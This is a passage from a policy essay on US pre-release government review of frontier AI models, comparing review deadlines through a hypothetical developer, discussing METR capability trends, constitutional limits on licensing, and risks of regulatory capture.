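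In July 2008 Congress passed a law ending the commission's special status in two years. The commission would then have to apply to the Medicare agency for approval and renew it, as its competitors did. A new competitor, the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas, won approval in September 2008. The commission got its approval and still accredits most American hospitals, so the reform had much less effect on the market than on who could remove the commission.

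The hospital case is a good reason never to name a single private verifier in an AI statute. The House bill names none, and it would require GAO to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

### One release under three clocks

A deadline protects a developer only if something definite happens when time runs out. A drug company that wants to test a new medicine on people applies to the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency has objected. But officials may rush to meet a deadline. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data.

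Suppose a developer called Kestrel gives a new model to government testers. In ten days of routine tests, they find a hint that the model could help someone attack the controls of a water plant. They need 25 more days to find out whether it could, so they have an answer on day 35.

**The 30-day window.** The June order's review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. On day 30 the testers still don't know. The order lets Kestrel give the model to trusted partners but doesn't address unfinished tests. Kestrel has heard about the hint and remembers what happened to Anthropic, so it will probably wait as long as officials want, and no record will show that anyone made it wait.

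**The normal limit for a CFIUS case is 105 days**, counting the investigation and its extension. With that limit, the testers would have their answer with 70 days left. The body could clear a safe model on day 36, but nothing would force it to, and a cautious official can always think of another test. The model may also be out of date by the end. A 105-day review that began on 26 June, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, would have ended on 9 October, 17 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.

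Under a 14-day limit with release by default, the model goes on sale with three weeks of testing left. If the hint was right, attackers may find the problem before the testers do. The testers know this in advance, so on day 13 they have a strong incentive to object based on the hint alone. A very short limit can therefore lead to releases before testing is finished and to blocks based on weak evidence.

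How much a wait costs depends on how fast AI is improving. The evaluator METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Over a wait of *d* days they therefore grow by a factor of

2^(d/110)

If the best available model can handle a 20-hour task when Kestrel submits its model, the frontier will have moved as follows by the end of each review.

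| Clock | What happens when time runs out | Time horizon of the best models by then | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, release by default | The developer may release | 22 hours (up 9%) | Untested releases, or blocks on a mere hint |
| 30-day window | Nothing definite | 24 hours (up 21%) | Delay that nobody records or explains |
| CFIUS's 105 days | Officials clear it, set conditions or refer it to the president | 39 hours (up 94%) | Safe models released late |

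These figures measure progress on tasks, mostly in software, rather than danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. If every developer waits 105 days, none loses ground to the others. But Kestrel loses ground when some rivals face no review, and makers of open models currently face none.

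A sensible law could combine the time limits. Kestrel could release its model after 14 days unless the testers asked in writing, with reasons, for a single 30-day extension. In the example, they would ask on day 13 and have their answer on day 35. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall, the release should require the testers' approval, and the developer should be able to go to court if they miss their deadline.

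The danger is that extensions become routine. CFIUS moved more than half of its 2025 notices into the longer investigation. The House bill has a similar weakness. A final order would lapse after 90 days, but the secretary could renew it indefinitely by making a new finding each time.

### What the US Constitution allows

Even a carefully limited licence could fail in court, for example if judges treat publishing a model as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. EFF, the digital rights group that brought the challenge, argues that limits on access to AI models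 raise the same constitutional concerns.

The parallel between source code and model weights is imperfect, because programmers read one another's source code, but nobody reads a model's weights to learn what its makers think. Other courts have held that the Constitution gives less protection to what a program does than to what it expresses. Training code and research papers have a much stronger claim to protection than weights do, so a rule that forbade researchers to publish would be the hardest to defend. A model's answers fall somewhere in between, because people have a right to receive information as well as to express it.

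If a court treated a licence as a restraint on speech, the government would need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law because an exhibitor could wait a long time for a court's decision. The Court required the censor to go to court, carry the burden of proof and act within a short fixed period. The House bill's 45 days without ordinary court review look risky under that standard.

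Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a matter of vast economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges have not deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Both changes make it harder to base a licensing system on general export law, and a specific statute would largely remove the difficulty. Congress must also keep private verifiers under an official's control. In 2022 an appeals court held that Congress had given too much power to a private body that wrote safety rules for horse racing. Congress amended the law within weeks, and courts have since disagreed about whether that was enough. The House bill reduces the risk of a similar ruling by leaving the decision to block a model to the commerce secretary.

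The Constitution also entitles people to a fair process before the government takes their property. Ralls already owned its wind farms, but it is less clear what a developer owns before it is allowed to sell its model. Congress could settle this by specifying whether a developer gains the right to a hearing when it finishes training the model or only when it releases it.

### Would rules entrench the gate?

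Some reasons, statistics and appeals would give away secrets, as security officials may object. But officials can publish the reasons after the developer has fixed the flaw, as CERT/CC does with software, and they can hear appeals in private.

They may also object that procedure is too slow for an emergency. The House bill lets the secretary act at once and explain afterwards, provided the secretary states in writing why there was no time to warn the developer. This is reasonable for a few days but harder to justify for the rest of the 45 days, when the emergency has passed and the secretary is still judging their own order.

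The shortage of expertise is an obstacle. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. A developer that barely met the bill's threshold for the heaviest duties would spend more than 200 times CAISI's current budget on AI every year. Elaborate rules would make the shortage worse at first, because the people who can test a model would also have to write reasons for decisions and attend hearings.

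The same shortage makes capture more likely. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, by Ziosi and others, notes that one of its 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper. But a law that excluded everyone with industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models, so verifiers will have to rely on disclosure, bans on judging a recent employer, and second opinions.

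Opponents of licensing object to any such statute because they fear it would make an irregular act routine. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser and still an adviser, and the economic official Ryan Baasch pushed for the clause in the June order that disclaims mandatory licensing, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The history of CFIUS supports their fear, since officials first obtained from Alcatel the power to reopen a cleared deal, and Congress later wrote that power into law.

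But the clause Sacks wanted did not prevent the June letter ten days later, and Sexton argues that the government already has a standing veto over which models reach the market. People who oppose such a veto also need a law, one that bars the government from using export controls to stop a release within the United States. If the law stays as it is, the government keeps the veto and doesn't have to hold a hearing.
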